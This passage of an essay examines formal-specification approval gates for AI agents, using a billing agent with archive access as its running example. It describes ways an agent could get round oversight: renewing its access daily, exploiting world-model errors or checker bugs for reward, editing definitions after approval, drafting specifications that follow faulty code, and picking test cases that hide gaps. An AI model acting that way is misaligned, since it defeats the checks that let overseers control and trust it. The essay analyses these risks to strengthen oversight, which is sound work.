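| Does its access end after 24 hours? | Yes, if the system's clock is right |
| Does the real permission system behave like the model in the proof? | No |
| Are the new invoices correct? | No |
| Will another program email them to customers? | No |
| Should billing write to the archive at all? | No |

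The last question mattered most on the night of the failure, because somebody had changed the job's settings that afternoon. A specification helps answer that question only if people choose $F$ beforehand. If the finance manager had named the folder for new invoices months earlier, the agent could not have proved that access to the archive met the specification, however urgent the invoices were. It could only have asked for a new specification, which is a request for more authority and needs a human decision.

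Deciding in advance also gives people more time. If the company spends five hours on a specification that covers 1,000 requests, that is 18 seconds per request, about as long as volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues spent on the shortest prompt. But a mistake in the specification affects all 1,000 requests. For example, this formula doesn't stop the agent from obtaining another 24 hours every day.

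### Actions that nobody can specify

Most consequential decisions have no agreed formal specification. A company can't write a formula for a fair dismissal or a wise choice of supplier, mainly because people disagree about what counts as either. The usual reply is that a specification doesn't have to capture everything good about an action. An agent proposing a 10,000-line change to the billing software could prove that the new code never alters a closed invoice and never sends data outside the company. The engineer reviewing the change would still have to judge whether it was worth making, but could rely on those two properties if the specification and the model behind it were right.

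Some good actions will also lack a proof. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 requests violate the specification, and the agent finds proofs for 60 of the other 90. If the remaining 40 go to a human, a quarter of the requests that person reads violate the specification, instead of a tenth. The person has fewer requests to read and more reason to be alert, but the agent can support these requests only with arguments.

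### When the model or the checker is wrong

A proof about a world model guarantees nothing about a world that behaves differently. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu concludes that accurate predictions don't establish that a model is safe to rely on, because errors at any stage, from observation to feedback, can lead to unsafe decisions. An agent that searches for provable plans may also choose plans whose proofs depend on the model's mistakes, even if it doesn't intend to exploit those mistakes.

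Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to err on the side of caution where feasible. In a cautious model of the archive, any program that can read a folder might publish its contents. The agent then couldn't prove that invoices stay private until somebody had dealt with the program that emails them. This caution works for permission systems, which have a limited number of rules. A model of a hospital or a market that allowed for everything that might happen would probably leave the agent unable to prove anything useful.

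The checker can fail too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Lean's developers fixed the bug, and the community has released a stricter checking program. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to find and exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

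### When the AI writes the specification

Few engineers can write formal specifications, so the AI will often draft them, and the engineer will have to decide whether the draft matches what the company wants. The risk that the AI persuades the engineer to approve something wrong then moves from the code to the specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that although developers can test code against a specification, only the user can say whether the specification is right.

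Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models write specifications that don't match the requirements. They gave three models a requirement in ordinary language and a short program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification that a verification tool could check the program against. The 903 faulty programs should have failed the check if the specifications were faithful.

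| Model | Faithful specifications | Faulty programs that passed | Of those, passed because the specification followed the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 83 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 33 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.3% | 69 | 36 |

The faithful share probably understates how well current systems perform. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning, and they couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful. The last column is more worrying for approval gates, because the models had the correct requirement and still sometimes described what the program did instead of what it should do. An agent that drafts a specification after choosing its action could make the same mistake, and its proof would be valid even though the specification was wrong.

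Errors also turn up in specifications that experts rely on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration that the statement was defective, for example because it was false or its assumptions could never hold. The variants overlap and some warnings are false alarms, so these counts don't give an error rate.

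A common trap in Lean is that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a payment agent must prove that "budget minus spending" never falls below zero. If the specification uses natural numbers, that statement is true whatever the agent spends.

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, found another defect in a benchmark's own reference specification for the area of a triangle. A misplaced condition makes the specification accept 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. They also wrote a specification that scored perfectly on tests of its outputs but accepted none of the inputs it was supposed to handle. Because they constructed this example, it shows that such tests can miss the problem but not how often the problem occurs.

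### Whether people notice

There is little direct evidence on whether people catch errors in formal specifications. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports a user study in which participants with some training in verification rated specifications for 14 functions without knowing where each came from. They rated the AI-written ones about as highly as the reference ones. This could mean that the AI's specifications were good, or that the participants couldn't tell good specifications from bad ones. An experiment with planted errors would distinguish the two explanations.

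Models are not yet reliable reviewers either. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reports that models agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 64% of the time on whether a specification contained an error. The models flagged too many specifications as wrong, so they may be useful for choosing which ones people should review.

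Trying to use a specification seems to reveal more than reading it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of open problems in Lean, calls it notoriously difficult to state a problem correctly without also proving it. Its maintainers regularly run AI systems on the statements, since an unexpectedly easy proof can expose a mistake. In *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers had an AI agent spend several hours trying to use their own Lean code to derive a result they believed was out of reach. Success would have suggested that a definition or an assumption was wrong. The company could similarly have a second agent look for the worst action that meets the billing specification, and that agent might well find the daily renewals.

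The proposer must also be unable to change the specification after approval, including the definitions it refers to. *h1* (2026), which audited problems from the same collection, describes submissions that could make the target statement trivially true by altering a definition it used. Similarly, an agent that can edit the list of folders called "billing output" can change what the formula means without persuading anyone to change the formula itself.

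Simple subject matter helps as well. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes conjectures about integer sequences as relatively safe to formalize because they involve only integers and basic operations, not objects that depend on long chains of definitions. Folders, operations and times are about as simple, but an engineer asked to approve a formula for "harm to customers" would have to trust whoever wrote the definitions.

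An engineer who can't read the formula could still judge concrete cases, such as whether billing may delete an invoice from March or write to the folder on the second night. Software can work out what the specification implies in each case and show where that differs from the engineer's answer. But if the agent that drafted the specification also picks the cases, it can leave out those that would expose a difference, so at least some should come from the engineer or the finance staff who use the archive.
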